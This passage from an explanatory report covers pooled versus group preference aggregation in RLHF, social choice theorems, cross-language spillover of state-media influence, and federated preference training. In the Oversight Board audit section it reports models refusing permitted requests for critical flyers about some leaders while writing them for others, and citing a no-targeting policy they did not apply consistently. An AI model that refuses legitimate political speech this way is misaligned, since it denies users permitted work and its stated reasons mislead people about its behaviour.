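Averaging recovers what people want if they differ only by random errors. Siththaranjan and colleagues show a weaker condition is enough for the reward model to order responses by average utility: people's deviations from the average need only be independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each one. Raters who are careless or in a bad mood roughly fit this description. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) summarizes a related finding by Shirali and colleagues that the error from pooling is a variance term reflecting how widely preferences are spread.

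A norm conflict violates the independence condition. In the grandmother example, Country B's users rate F 0.36 above the overall average and D 0.36 below it, so anyone who deviates upwards on one response deviates downwards on the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model can put some responses in the wrong order even when the majority favours the response with higher average utility in every pair, because the model ranks responses by their overall win rates.

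Pooling is also harmless when the prompt reveals the user's country, as a question in Portuguese about a hospital in Recife almost certainly does. A partial clue helps too. Suppose that 90% of Country A's users write in one language and 90% of Country B's in another. D then wins 82% of the comparisons in the first language, and F wins 87% in the second. If the assistant gives the winning answer in each language, average utility is 0.71, compared with 0.64 for the best single answer and 0.76 if the assistant always knew the country. The 10% of users in each country who write in the other language get the wrong answer.

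Brodkey and Tamez (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that assistants with user accounts can draw on custom instructions, settings and stored memories as well as the prompt. The paper extends the β/2 guarantee from the whole population to chosen groups of users.

### Does Arrow's theorem rule out fair averaging?

Some researchers argue that no training method can solve the problem. Their argument rests on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, about rules that turn individuals' rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet four conditions at once. The rule must give a consistent ranking whatever people prefer, and it must rank one option above another if everyone does. No one person may dictate the result, and the collective order of two options must depend only on how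 individuals order those two, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF and concludes that no unique voting rule can align a model through a democratic process. That still leaves many reasonable rules to choose from. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) gives an example in which three well-known voting rules each produce a different winner from the same 23 ballots. It interprets Arrow's theorem to mean that a rule has to give up some independence, not that fair aggregation is hopeless.

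Arrow's theorem doesn't explain the original grandmother example either. With only two options, majority rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, yet always answering D still has a distortion of 1.78 because majority rule ignores how strongly people prefer one answer to the other.

With three or more responses, pooled RLHF avoids dictatorship by violating independence. Adding G to the example reverses the order of D and F, although nobody has changed their mind about either. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) argues that a good rule should allow this. Suppose 45% of voters rank x first, z second and y third, while 55% rank y first, x second and z third. Borda count puts x first. If the 45% move z to the bottom, y wins, even though everyone still orders x and y as before. Maskin argues that people who place z between x and y probably have a stronger preference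 between the two, so z's position is evidence of how strong that preference is.

Maskin relaxes Arrow's independence condition so that the collective order of two options may also depend on how many others each person ranks between them. Borda count is the only rule that meets this relaxed condition and several standard ones. Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, and *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite numbers. This is a serious argument for Borda count, which RLHF approximates, but it is weaker for generated text. If a model has written six versions of one answer, the number of responses ranked between two others depends on what the model tends to write as well as on how people feel about the responses.

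Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings. Gârbacea, who cites it in arguing for personalization, grants that its formal conditions don't transfer directly to RLHF, which learns numerical rewards from probabilistic choices. When individual utilities are available, however, researchers use a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to argue that an AI system should maximize a weighted sum of them, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains. The theorem doesn't supply the weights, so somebody has to decide how much each country counts. It also requires utilities that can be compared between people, and Maskin doubts that anyone can verify such numbers.

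Mishra's other argument uses Amartya Sen's theorem about choices that are a person's own business, such as the colour of their walls. Sen proved that no collective rule can guarantee at least two people the final say over such choices and also respect every unanimous preference. Mishra infers that a model can't respect everyone's private ethical preferences and recommends models aligned with particular groups. But an assistant that can tell the countries apart doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. Separate answers satisfy both countries as long as each cares only about its own, but people who hold a norm often care about what others are told too. If users in Country A think it wrong for any family to hide a diagnosis, they will object to the answer that Country B receives.

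## How one country's norms reach users in other countries

If Countries A and B use different languages, a single assistant could give each country the answer it prefers about the grandmother's diagnosis. This works only if the assistant learns each language's answer only from feedback in that language. But the same weights handle every language and topic, so an adjustment that fits ratings in Portuguese also changes what the model writes in Thai, a little or a lot. Spillover is a change in answers for one country or language caused by data or feedback from another.

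### Why languages and topics don't stay separate

A very simple reward model shows the mechanism. Suppose it represents the grandmother question as a list of numbers, x₁ in Country A's language and x₂ in Country B's, scaled so that x₁ · x₁ and x₂ · x₂ both equal 1. The score gap between Response D (tell her) and Response F (let the family decide) is

r(D) − r(F) = w · x,

where w holds the weights, which start at zero. Each comparison in Country A's language changes w by some multiple of x₁. If this raises the gap in A's language by 0.1, it raises the gap in B's language by 0.1 × (x₁ · x₂). When the overlap x₁ · x₂ is 0.5, half of what the model learns in one language carries over to the other.

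If all the feedback comes from Country A, whose users choose D 88.1% of the time, training settles on a gap of 2 in their language. The gap in Country B's language becomes 1, so the reward model predicts that D would win 73% of comparisons there, although Country B's users would almost never choose D.

Enough feedback from Country B would correct this, because a model with an overlap below 1 can fit both languages exactly. Spillover therefore matters most for countries that supply little feedback of their own. It often helps them, because feedback from another country is better than none where the two countries agree. In a large model, the overlap is not a single number and changes during training, so researchers have to measure spillover by experiment.

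### Does training carry over to other languages?

Early experiments mainly tested whether safety training carries over. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, paid native speakers of eight languages to write about 900 harmful prompts per language and label each harm as global or local. Asking how to kill oneself is a global harm because people everywhere recognize it as harmful. A Filipino prompt asking why the Badjao shouldn't get an education is a local harm, because seeing its full harm requires knowing that the Philippine education system has left out this indigenous group. Local harms made up 34% of the 7,419 prompts, with shares ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

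The researchers, most of them at the AI company Cohere, used a language model to expand 100 of the prompts in each language into a larger set. Two models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 picked the better answer. This produced 5,457 safety examples, which the team mixed with 30,000 ordinary ones to train a small model in six languages. Training the model to imitate the preferred answers and then applying direct preference optimization (DPO) cut harmful outputs by 54.7%.

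Training on local harms alone reduced global harms by 77.8%, beating training on global harms alone by a margin of 11.6%. Training on global harms also reduced local ones, though by less. So a model that learns to refuse requests to insult the Badjao also becomes less likely to help with suicide, a change that people in both Manila and Madrid presumably welcome.

The experiment provides little evidence about norm conflicts, because GPT-4 made every choice between answers. The behavior that spread was probably a general habit of declining offensive requests. This habit would be a nuisance if feedback from one country taught a model to decline requests that people in another country consider harmless.

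Knowledge of how people in a particular culture think seems to spread less readily than caution. The review *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) concludes that training on many languages does not automatically produce cultural competence, which often requires native raters or specially designed supervision. A model can therefore write fluent Thai while following norms it learned mostly from English.

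*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) compared several models before and after training for particular cultures. All of them matched their target groups better afterwards, with gains from 1.7 (Gemma-2) to 11.9 (Mistral) on the study's alignment scale, but the cultural diversity of their answers fell substantially. The study suggests that the models may have moved towards one dominant pattern of response without gaining a finer understanding of each culture. Spillover between groups could produce this result, and a company that tracked only the average match would miss it.

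### An experiment with scripted news

*State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026), provides a more direct test of whether a political attitude can carry over from one language to another. It reports six studies of how government control of the media affects language models. One was a training experiment on Llama 2 13B, a small Meta model that had been trained on relatively little Chinese text.

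The team continued the model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date
- a random sample of Chinese web pages, excluding both kinds of news

Each version then received the same standard English-language training in how to respond to users. The team compared each version's answers to 144 prompts about China with those of the original model.

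After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the more pro-government answer in Chinese almost 80% of the time. All three sets of documents made the model's answers more pro-government, but the scripted news had the largest effect. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it is. A version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country, while a version trained on 64,000 ordinary web pages still called it autocratic.

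Training on scripted news also made the model's answers more favourable in traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean. Traditional Chinese also shares the most tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, with the simplified Chinese of the training articles, followed by Japanese and then Korean. English answers shifted too. A Japanese user of this model would get answers slanted by articles they may never have seen and perhaps couldn't read.

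The experiment used pretraining data and no user ratings. It shows that a political attitude can spread from one language to another through shared weights, which makes it plausible that norms learned from ratings spread too. But RLHF uses different data and a different training signal, so the effect could be much larger or smaller. To measure it, a company could add one country's ratings to the pool and see how answers change in the languages of countries that supplied none.

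### State media inside commercial models

The experiment matters for commercial assistants only if their training data included this kind of text. Waight's team searched CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from the web, for long passages that also appeared in 530,694 scripted newspaper articles or in 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese-language documents (1.64%) matched, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, so a company that excluded those sites would still keep most of the material.

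OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data, so researchers tested whether five of the companies' models had memorized distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. Given the first ten words, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

Researchers then asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared unlabelled pairs of answers, all translated into a single language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. On questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time.

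To cover more models and countries, the team used a language model as the judge. Its figures were 72.6% for GPT-3.5 (close to the human result), 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus. Some of the models also answered more favourably about Russia and North Korea when prompted in Chinese. The gap in answers about China persisted with questions that real people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes an example in which ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition.

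People in Vancouver who ask in Mandarin get answers closer to the Chinese government's view than neighbours who ask in English. A company could give both groups the same answer by translating every question into English first. Waight and colleagues point out that this would remove the visible difference between languages but not the underlying influence.

The sixth study covers 37 countries that each contain more than 70% of the world's speakers of some language, with about 134 prompts per country. Where press freedom was low, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the national language than in English. Where it was high, the two languages gave similar results, or the national language gave slightly more critical ones. People who write in Chinese may be warmer about China regardless of state control, but ordinary patriotism doesn't easily explain the pattern across countries,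 since Danes and Finns presumably have some as well. The pattern is still a correlation, and countries with a free press also differ from the others in wealth and in how much they publish online.

These audits used models from 2023 and 2024. On a companion website, Waight and colleagues repeated the tests of memorized phrases, of Chinese against English prompts, and of press freedom with models current in 2026, and the main results held. Every newer model answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, lower press freedom went with more pro-government answers (a correlation of −0.89). Newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases than older ones did. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, strongly favoured China's government in both languages, and comparing answers between languages understates such a slant.

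This influence doesn't require a plan to shape chatbots, and ABC News reports that the researchers found no evidence of one. State outlets often publish without a paywall, so their articles are easy to collect. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot of consistently worded text in a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. Their smaller study of vaccination schedules suggests that institutions other than state media can influence models in the same way. In that case the influence is useful, because parents need the schedule for their own country.

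### The Oversight Board's audit

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports an audit of ten models, including one of Meta's, that tested whether other countries' norms reach an English-speaking user in Australia. The Board makes binding decisions on disputed posts on Meta's platforms. Meta funds it through an independent trust but had no role in the audit.

The Board chose five jurisdictions that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It picked four targets in each: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. It used seven prompts for each target. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick),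 three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked for content that justified violence or joked about it.

The Board planned to collect 14,000 responses from ten models, with five repetitions of each prompt. In March 2026 it collected 13,524 and lost the rest to technical errors. It sent every prompt in English from an Australian internet address and turned off the optional safety filters of the cloud services that hosted the models, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. Blocking by country, which can at least limit a restriction to the country that requires it, had no visible effect. The Board tested the underlying models, so a consumer chatbot built on one of them may behave differently.

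Models refused 34% of requests for critical material about restrictive jurisdictions and 14% of those about permissive ones. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board put the odds of refusal at 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 27, so the direction is much clearer than the size. These are the rates for eight of the models:

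| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The overall averages imply that Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini refused about two thirds of requests about restrictive jurisdictions. Both also refused requests about less restrictive ones. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, refused 47.5% of requests about Chile, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

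*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that models refused 45% of requests for critical material about China. CounterVortex's *AI chatbots shill for repressive regimes* lists China, Thailand, Cambodia and Saudi Arabia as having the highest refusal rates. Despite its robust protections for speech, Taiwan ranked fifth, ahead of Turkey. Models refused about 24% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 11% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four.

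The contrast was sharpest for flyers about named leaders, with five attempts for each leader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Some of its refusals cited a policy of not targeting any political leader, which it didn't follow for Trump. The Board warns that a model's stated reasons don't reliably explain its behaviour. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote all the flyers about Trump and King Charles, but it refused four of the five about the Thai king and all five about the king of Cambodia.

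Models declined requests for opinions, however, at the same rate of 41% for both groups of jurisdictions. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, but also more likely to find no good reason to protest against the restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick always said no when it gave an opinion on whether to support a restrictive government, yet it often advised against protesting too. The two DeepSeek models never found a good reason to protest against Chinese authorities. Requests involving violence showed no significant difference between the groups, because models refused more than 90% of them in both.

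### What could explain the refusals

The Board says it cannot determine the cause. It suggests that weak associations in the training data may explain some of the differences, and that the more consistent behaviour probably comes from later training. Suzor, a Board member, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that inadequate checking by companies, rather than deliberate censorship, could account for many of the effects. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate* that Meta declined to comment and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not respond.

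Pretraining text, the obvious explanation after the *Nature* paper, doesn't fit the audit's results well. State media in that text should make a model speak well of a government, but apart from DeepSeek, the models in the audit mostly didn't speak well of the restrictive governments. Grok 4 Fast, for example, gave a favourable opinion of China's authorities in 2% of its answers. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also behaved very differently from each other, although Google made both and probably drew on similar web text. Pretraining may contribute less directly, by teaching the model facts about the law. A model that has learned that Thailand punishes insults to its king, and has separately learned not to help people break the law, could refuse without having absorbed any royalist sentiment.

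Researchers could test this with a model whose developer has released versions from before and after the later stages of training. If the earlier version is already much more likely to refuse a request about the Thai king than one about King Charles, pretraining is enough to explain the gap. If the gap appears only in the finished version, later training must have created it or at least brought it out.

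Ratings from users in the restrictive countries are the least convincing explanation. OpenAI doesn't operate in China, and Cambodia is too small to supply much feedback to any company, yet both are among the four jurisdictions with the highest refusal rates. Paid raters elsewhere are a more plausible explanation, especially if they are instructed to reward caution about legal risk. A company could check by using its reward model to score a flyer and a refusal for each leader. It could then retrain the reward model without the ratings from one country, or without those collected under one set of instructions, and see whether the gap between leaders closes. This test would show whether feedback causes spillover here, but only the companies have the data to run it.

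Companies have commercial and legal reasons for caution, and some of the results are consistent with this. Models refused flyers more often than limericks. The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, similarly found that most models write abstract arguments more readily than social media posts, which it thinks may reflect greater sensitivity to content that people can act on or spread. But if companies had a deliberate policy of following local law, refusals should match those laws more closely. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer about President Erdoğan, even though Turkey enforces laws against criticizing its leaders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused four of the five flyers about President Lai of Taiwan, which enforces no such laws. A vague association between certain places and political trouble, picked up somewhere in training, fits these cases better than a written rule. Records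 of government requests and of the companies' instructions to raters would show whether such a rule exists, and the Board has asked companies to disclose how they respond to government requests.

Concern for the user's safety is a stronger explanation than the Board's framing suggests. The flyer prompt began by stating that there was a protest in the country concerned. The model probably couldn't see the Australian address, so it had good reason to infer that the user was in Thailand, where distributing the flyer could lead to prison. Models' reasoning on the opinion questions fits this explanation. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive jurisdictions, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers for permissive ones. However, that reasoning may not reveal the real cause, and concern for safety doesn't explain the results for Taiwan.

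Changing the location in the prompt would help show why the models refuse. Researchers could ask for a flyer against Xi Jinping for a protest in Beijing, then for the same flyer for a protest outside the Chinese consulate in Brisbane. If the models refuse only the Beijing request, they are mostly responding to danger where they assume the user is, and Australian demonstrators have less to worry about than the Board fears. If they refuse both, they are restricting speech that is legal in Australia, and researchers would then need to find out which stage of training caused this.

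## Federated training: keeping the feedback in each country

Federated learning trains a shared model without gathering everyone's feedback in one place. Each data holder, called a client, keeps its own records and sends only model updates or scores to a central server. A client can be one person's phone or a data centre that holds a whole country's ratings. When the training works perfectly, it produces the same model as pooled feedback would, so a country that would be disadvantaged by pooling is still disadvantaged.

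### One round of federated averaging

Most federated methods build on federated averaging, which a team at Google introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). Each round has four steps:

1. The server chooses some of the clients and sends them the current weights.
2. Each chosen client k trains the model on its own nₖ examples, usually for many steps, and arrives at new weights wₖ.
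3. The client sends wₖ back to the server.
4. The server averages the results, counting each client in proportion to its data:

w = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ, where n is the total number of examples.

In McMahan and colleagues' experiments, training for many steps between averages cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. This works only because all clients start each round from the same weights. When the team averaged two digit-recognition models, the result was better than either model if both had started from the same weights, but bad if they had started from different random weights.

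If each client instead takes a single step using all its data, the weighted average of those steps equals the step that pooled training would take. In the grandmother example, Country A's ratings pull the score gap between D (tell her) and F (let the family decide) towards 2, and Country B's pull it towards −10. With weights of 60% and 40%, the pulls balance at a gap of 0.114, as they did under global averaging, and the assistant again answers D 91% of the time.

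### What stays private

The raw conversations and ratings stay with the client, but the updates can reveal some of their content. McMahan and colleagues point out that in a simple model with one weight per word, the weights that change show exactly which words a person typed. Updates can reveal preferences just as easily. If a user has rated only the grandmother question, their update raises the score gap if they chose D and lowers it if they chose F, so the server can tell which they chose from the sign of the change.

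Combining many users' updates before they leave the country hides individuals better than sending each one separately, though the country's overall preference remains visible. Developers can also encrypt updates so that the server can read only their sum, or add random noise to them (differential privacy). If the AI company runs the national data centre, it still holds everyone's ratings, and the only gain for users is that the ratings stay in the country.

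### Client drift

Long local training can pull the averaged model away from the joint optimum when clients' data differ. Suppose a model has a single weight w and two clients that count equally. Client 1's loss is w² and Client 2's is 9(w − 1)². The total loss is lowest where 2w + 18(w − 1) = 0, which gives w = 0.9. But if each client trains all the way to its own optimum, one returns 0, the other returns 1, and the server's average is 0.5. This average doesn't account for Client 2's loss being much steeper. More rounds don't help, because each client returns to its own optimum every time. The total loss is 2.5 at w = 0.5, compared with 0.9 at the joint optimum.

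Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019), in *SCAFFOLD*, call this problem client drift. They prove that it persists even when every client takes part in every round and uses all its data at each step. With a step size of 0.01, the example settles at these values:

| Local steps per round | Final value of w |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 0.825 |
| 100 | 0.536 |
| No limit | 0.500 |

Smaller steps reduce drift but make less progress per round. Ten steps of a tenth the size lead to 0.893. Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, derives the same trade-off for federated DPO, using a simplified policy rather than a neural network. In Jiang's error bound, the term for differences between clients grows with the number of local steps and with the square of the step size.

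### Correcting drift

*Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (Li, Sahu and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early correction called FedProx. It adds a penalty of (μ/2)‖w − w₀‖² to each client's loss, where w₀ is the weights the server sent out. This keeps clients near the shared model. With μ = 18, the example settles at 0.83 even if clients train until they can improve no further. Larger values of μ bring it closer to 0.9 but slow it down. Li and colleagues report that FedProx raised accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points in tests with very different clients. FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow devices, so the penalty may not account for all of the gain.

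SCAFFOLD estimates the drift and subtracts it. Each client keeps a record of its own gradient (the slope of its loss), the server keeps the average of these records, and each local step follows

client's gradient − client's recorded gradient + average gradient.

At w = 0.9, Client 1's gradient is 1.8, Client 2's is −1.8, and the average is 0. Once the records are accurate, the corrected gradient is zero for both clients, and neither moves away from 0.9 however long it trains. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) likewise defines the ideal correction as the one that brings all clients to the same optimum. However, each client has to send a second set of numbers as large as its update and store its record between rounds. A national data centre could easily do this, unlike a phone that takes part only once.

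Karimireddy and colleagues prove that SCAFFOLD converges no matter how much the clients differ. Jiang argues that, in the worst case, no algorithm for federated DPO can remove the error caused by client differences, which is hard to reconcile with the SCAFFOLD result.

Experiments with language models mostly limit drift by keeping local training short. In *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), for example, clients take 30 steps per round. Clients also tend to train adapters, small add-on sets of weights, because whole models are too large to send. *Vision Paper* (Jiang, Liu and Sarkar, 2026) estimates that each client would have to send about 280 GB per round for a model with 70 billion weights, but 670 MB for an adapter to a model with 7 billion.

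Averaging adapters introduces another error. The usual kind of adapter changes a weight matrix by the product of two smaller matrices, B × A, and averaging A and B separately doesn't give the average of the clients' products. In an extreme case, one client has A = B = 1 and the other has A = B = −1. Both clients' changes equal 1, but A and B each average to 0, so the combined change is 0. Freezing one of the two matrices at a shared value avoids this error.

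DPO complicates this further because it scores responses relative to a reference policy, normally the starting one. Clients with different references are in effect optimizing different rewards. Jiang and colleagues propose that the server regularly reset every client's reference to the current shared policy. They tested this with five simulated clients, 120 comparisons and a tiny model of 16 million weights. The loss fell to about 0.62 with the resets but stayed near 0.69 without them, which is the loss of a policy that has learned nothing. Training on pooled data reached 0.42, so most of the gap between federated and pooled training remained. Each reset also lets the policy move further from its original starting point, which weakens the KL penalty.

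### Why better algorithms don't settle a norm conflict

Jiang and colleagues also describe conflicting preferences as a form of client drift, but the two problems have different remedies. Drift is an optimization error: training settles at 0.5 instead of 0.9, and a better algorithm can fix that. But even at exactly 0.9, Client 1 has a loss of 0.81 when it could have had 0, and any change that helps Client 1 raises the total loss. The norm conflict is this remaining loss, which no optimizer can remove.

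A simple way to tell them apart is to train on the pooled data as well. Pooled training has no clients and so no client drift, and whatever it fails to fit must have another cause. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*, made this comparison with 40 simulated clients in four groups. The groups held opposite preferences about whether responses should be elementary or PhD-level, and humorous or not. The figures below are the percentages of choices that each reward model predicted correctly:

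| Training | Four groups of 10 | Groups of 15, 15, 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 50.5% | 59.9% |
| Federated | 50.4% | 61.8% |
| A separate model for each group | 92.2% | 92.1% |

With groups of equal size, pooled and federated training both did no better than chance, so drift can't explain the failure. With groups of unequal size, federated training favored the majority, as global averaging does. The federated model predicted 98% of the choices in one large group and only about 10% in one small group.

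These simulated clients disagree more neatly than people do. When Kim and colleagues used summary comparisons from 34 real annotators, federated training reached 60.8% accuracy and pooled training 58.1%, from a single run of each. A shared model could evidently learn more from real disagreement than from the simulated kind, and federation didn't reduce accuracy. The paper focuses mainly on the next step, in which each client adapts the shared model to its own data. Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, similarly let each client keep a private adapter and average only the base model.

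Correcting drift can even make the outcome of a norm conflict worse. Suppose that in the grandmother example each country trains its own score gap to the optimum before the server averages the gaps. Country A returns 2 and Country B returns −10, so the weighted average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−10) = −2.8. The reward model strongly favours F, the response with the higher average utility. Each country's gap is β times its difference in utility, so averaging the gaps averages the utilities and gives strong preferences more weight. A perfect drift correction would bring the gap back to 0.114, and the assistant would go back to choosing D.

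This result is lucky and can't be relied on, because a large network's weights don't correspond to utilities so neatly. Country B's users also choose D so rarely that a sample of just a few thousand comparisons would probably all favour F. Country B's gap would then keep growing for as long as training continued, and the most unanimous country would dominate the average, whether or not its people cared the most.

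### Experiments with preferences

Federated methods for preference training differ mainly in what each client sends. In *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2024), each client trains the whole policy and sends its weight changes. In a test using ten people's ratings from the film site MovieLens, accuracy in predicting high ratings rose from 63% to 78% in five rounds. In another test, five clients, each with about 10,000 film reviews, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write reviews with a particular sentiment. The average reward rose from 0.52 to 0.68 and exceeded that of pooled training after about 1,500 samples.

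Software simulated the feedback in both tests, and the GPT-2 result comes from a single run. The rewards of the GPT-2 clients also conflicted little. Each combined sentiment and fluency, with between 10% and 90% of the weight on sentiment, and no client rewarded the opposite of what another rewarded.

In FedBis, a method by Wu and colleagues, clients' devices train a preference selector, a model that reads two responses and picks the better one, instead of the assistant itself. This takes less computation than training an ordinary reward model, although some selectors in the tests were as large as the assistant or larger. The server averages the selectors, has the assistant write several responses to the server's own prompts, and uses the averaged selector to choose between them. It then trains the assistant on these choices with DPO.

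The team tested FedBis on summaries of Reddit posts, with 53 annotators as the clients and 500 rounds of training. A language model compared the resulting summaries with ones written by people. Llama 2 7B won 77% of these comparisons before any preference training. Federated DPO, in which clients train the main model directly, left that figure at 77%, while FedBis raised it to between 86% and 92%, depending on which model served as the selector. With the smaller Gemma 2B, federated DPO lowered the win rate from 67% to 49%, and FedBis raised it to at least 77%. Wu and colleagues suggest that FedBis does better because it trains the model on responses like its own. If so, much of the gain comes from the choice of training text, not where the preferences are stored. The main results don't include a selector trained on pooled data, so they don't show how much federation lowers performance.

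A variant called FedBiscuit groups clients with similar preferences, trains a selector for each group and lets the selectors vote, so a group in the minority still loses. On the summaries, it usually did no better than FedBis. The annotators had met regularly to agree on standards, so there was little conflict between them. The second task, answering questions, used Reddit votes divided among 200 simulated clients. There, Llama 2 beat GPT-4 in 4.8% of comparisons before training, in at most 5.3% with FedBis and in at most 5.6% with FedBiscuit. The margins of error are 0.3 to 0.4 points, so it is hard to tell which method is better.

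Only Srewa and colleagues treat whole countries as clients. The server's model, Gemma 2B, reads a multiple-choice question from the Pew surveys and predicts how people would answer. Each country compares this prediction with an estimate of its own population's answers and returns a score for how closely the two match. The server combines the scores and trains the model itself, so client drift can't affect that training. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) develops this design with a new way of combining the scores.

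| Method | Clients in the tests | What they send | Who trains the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRLHF | Film viewers, review sites | Changes to the policy's weights | Clients |
| Federated DPO | Annotators, simulated users | Weights, usually of an adapter | Clients |
| FedBis | Annotators, simulated users | Weights of a preference selector | Server |
| FedBiscuit | Annotators, simulated users | Selector weights, and how well each selector fits their data | Server |
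| Srewa and colleagues | Countries | A score for each answer | Server |

Sending less data can reveal more. A few scores take up almost no space but show directly which answers a country dislikes, while an update to millions of weights is much harder to interpret. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), clients also share summaries of their inferred preferences so that similar clients can learn from each other. This openness is useful for handling norm conflicts. If the server receives separate scores, its operators can see that Country B strongly objects to D and decide how much that should count, whereas averaging everyone's weights would hide the objection.

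None of these experiments used ratings that people in several countries gave to AI replies. A researcher could run such an experiment with PRISM or Community Alignment by treating each country as a client and comparing the result with that of pooled training.

### Federated systems in use

No major assistant is publicly known to learn people's preferences through federated training. Meta, for example, gathered its Love Reactions in one dataset. In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues were still arguing against the "centralization assumption", their term for the idea that developers must collect preference data in one place.

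Federated learning is well established for other tasks. Google has used it for years to train the models that suggest the next word on its Gboard phone keyboard, and Apple has used it to help Siri recognize a phone owner's voice. Twenty medical institutions around the world used it to train a model that predicts how much oxygen Covid-19 patients will need. In these tasks, the right answer becomes known without anyone having to judge it. The next word is whatever the person typed, and the hospital eventually finds out how much oxygen the patient needed. Hospitals may therefore have very different patients without disagreeing about what the right prediction would have been.

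Apple has come closer to preference training with Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. In 2025 it described a system in which participating devices compare invented emails with real ones and report, with added noise, which invented email matches best. Apple uses these reports to make its synthetic training text more realistic, not to learn which answers people prefer.

Companies that run assistants in the cloud have less reason to adopt federated training. Their servers already have the text of each conversation, because the assistant needs it to respond. Methods in which clients train the policy would also require the company to send its model's weights to phones or to data centres in many countries, and most leading companies guard those weights closely. FedBis and the scoring method avoid that problem because the main model stays on the server.

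### Does federation satisfy data-localization law?

Federated training can help a company comply with a law about where it keeps records, but such laws usually have other requirements too. Jiang and colleagues call the approach "architecturally compliant", though they say compliance depends on the implementation and the jurisdiction.

The claim is strongest for rules about storage. Russia, for instance, requires companies to keep Russians' personal data in databases inside the country, and a client in Moscow could hold the ratings. But if the assistant runs on servers in Virginia, every question leaves the country before anyone rates the reply. To keep both the questions and the ratings in Russia, a company would have to run the assistant there as well as train it there.

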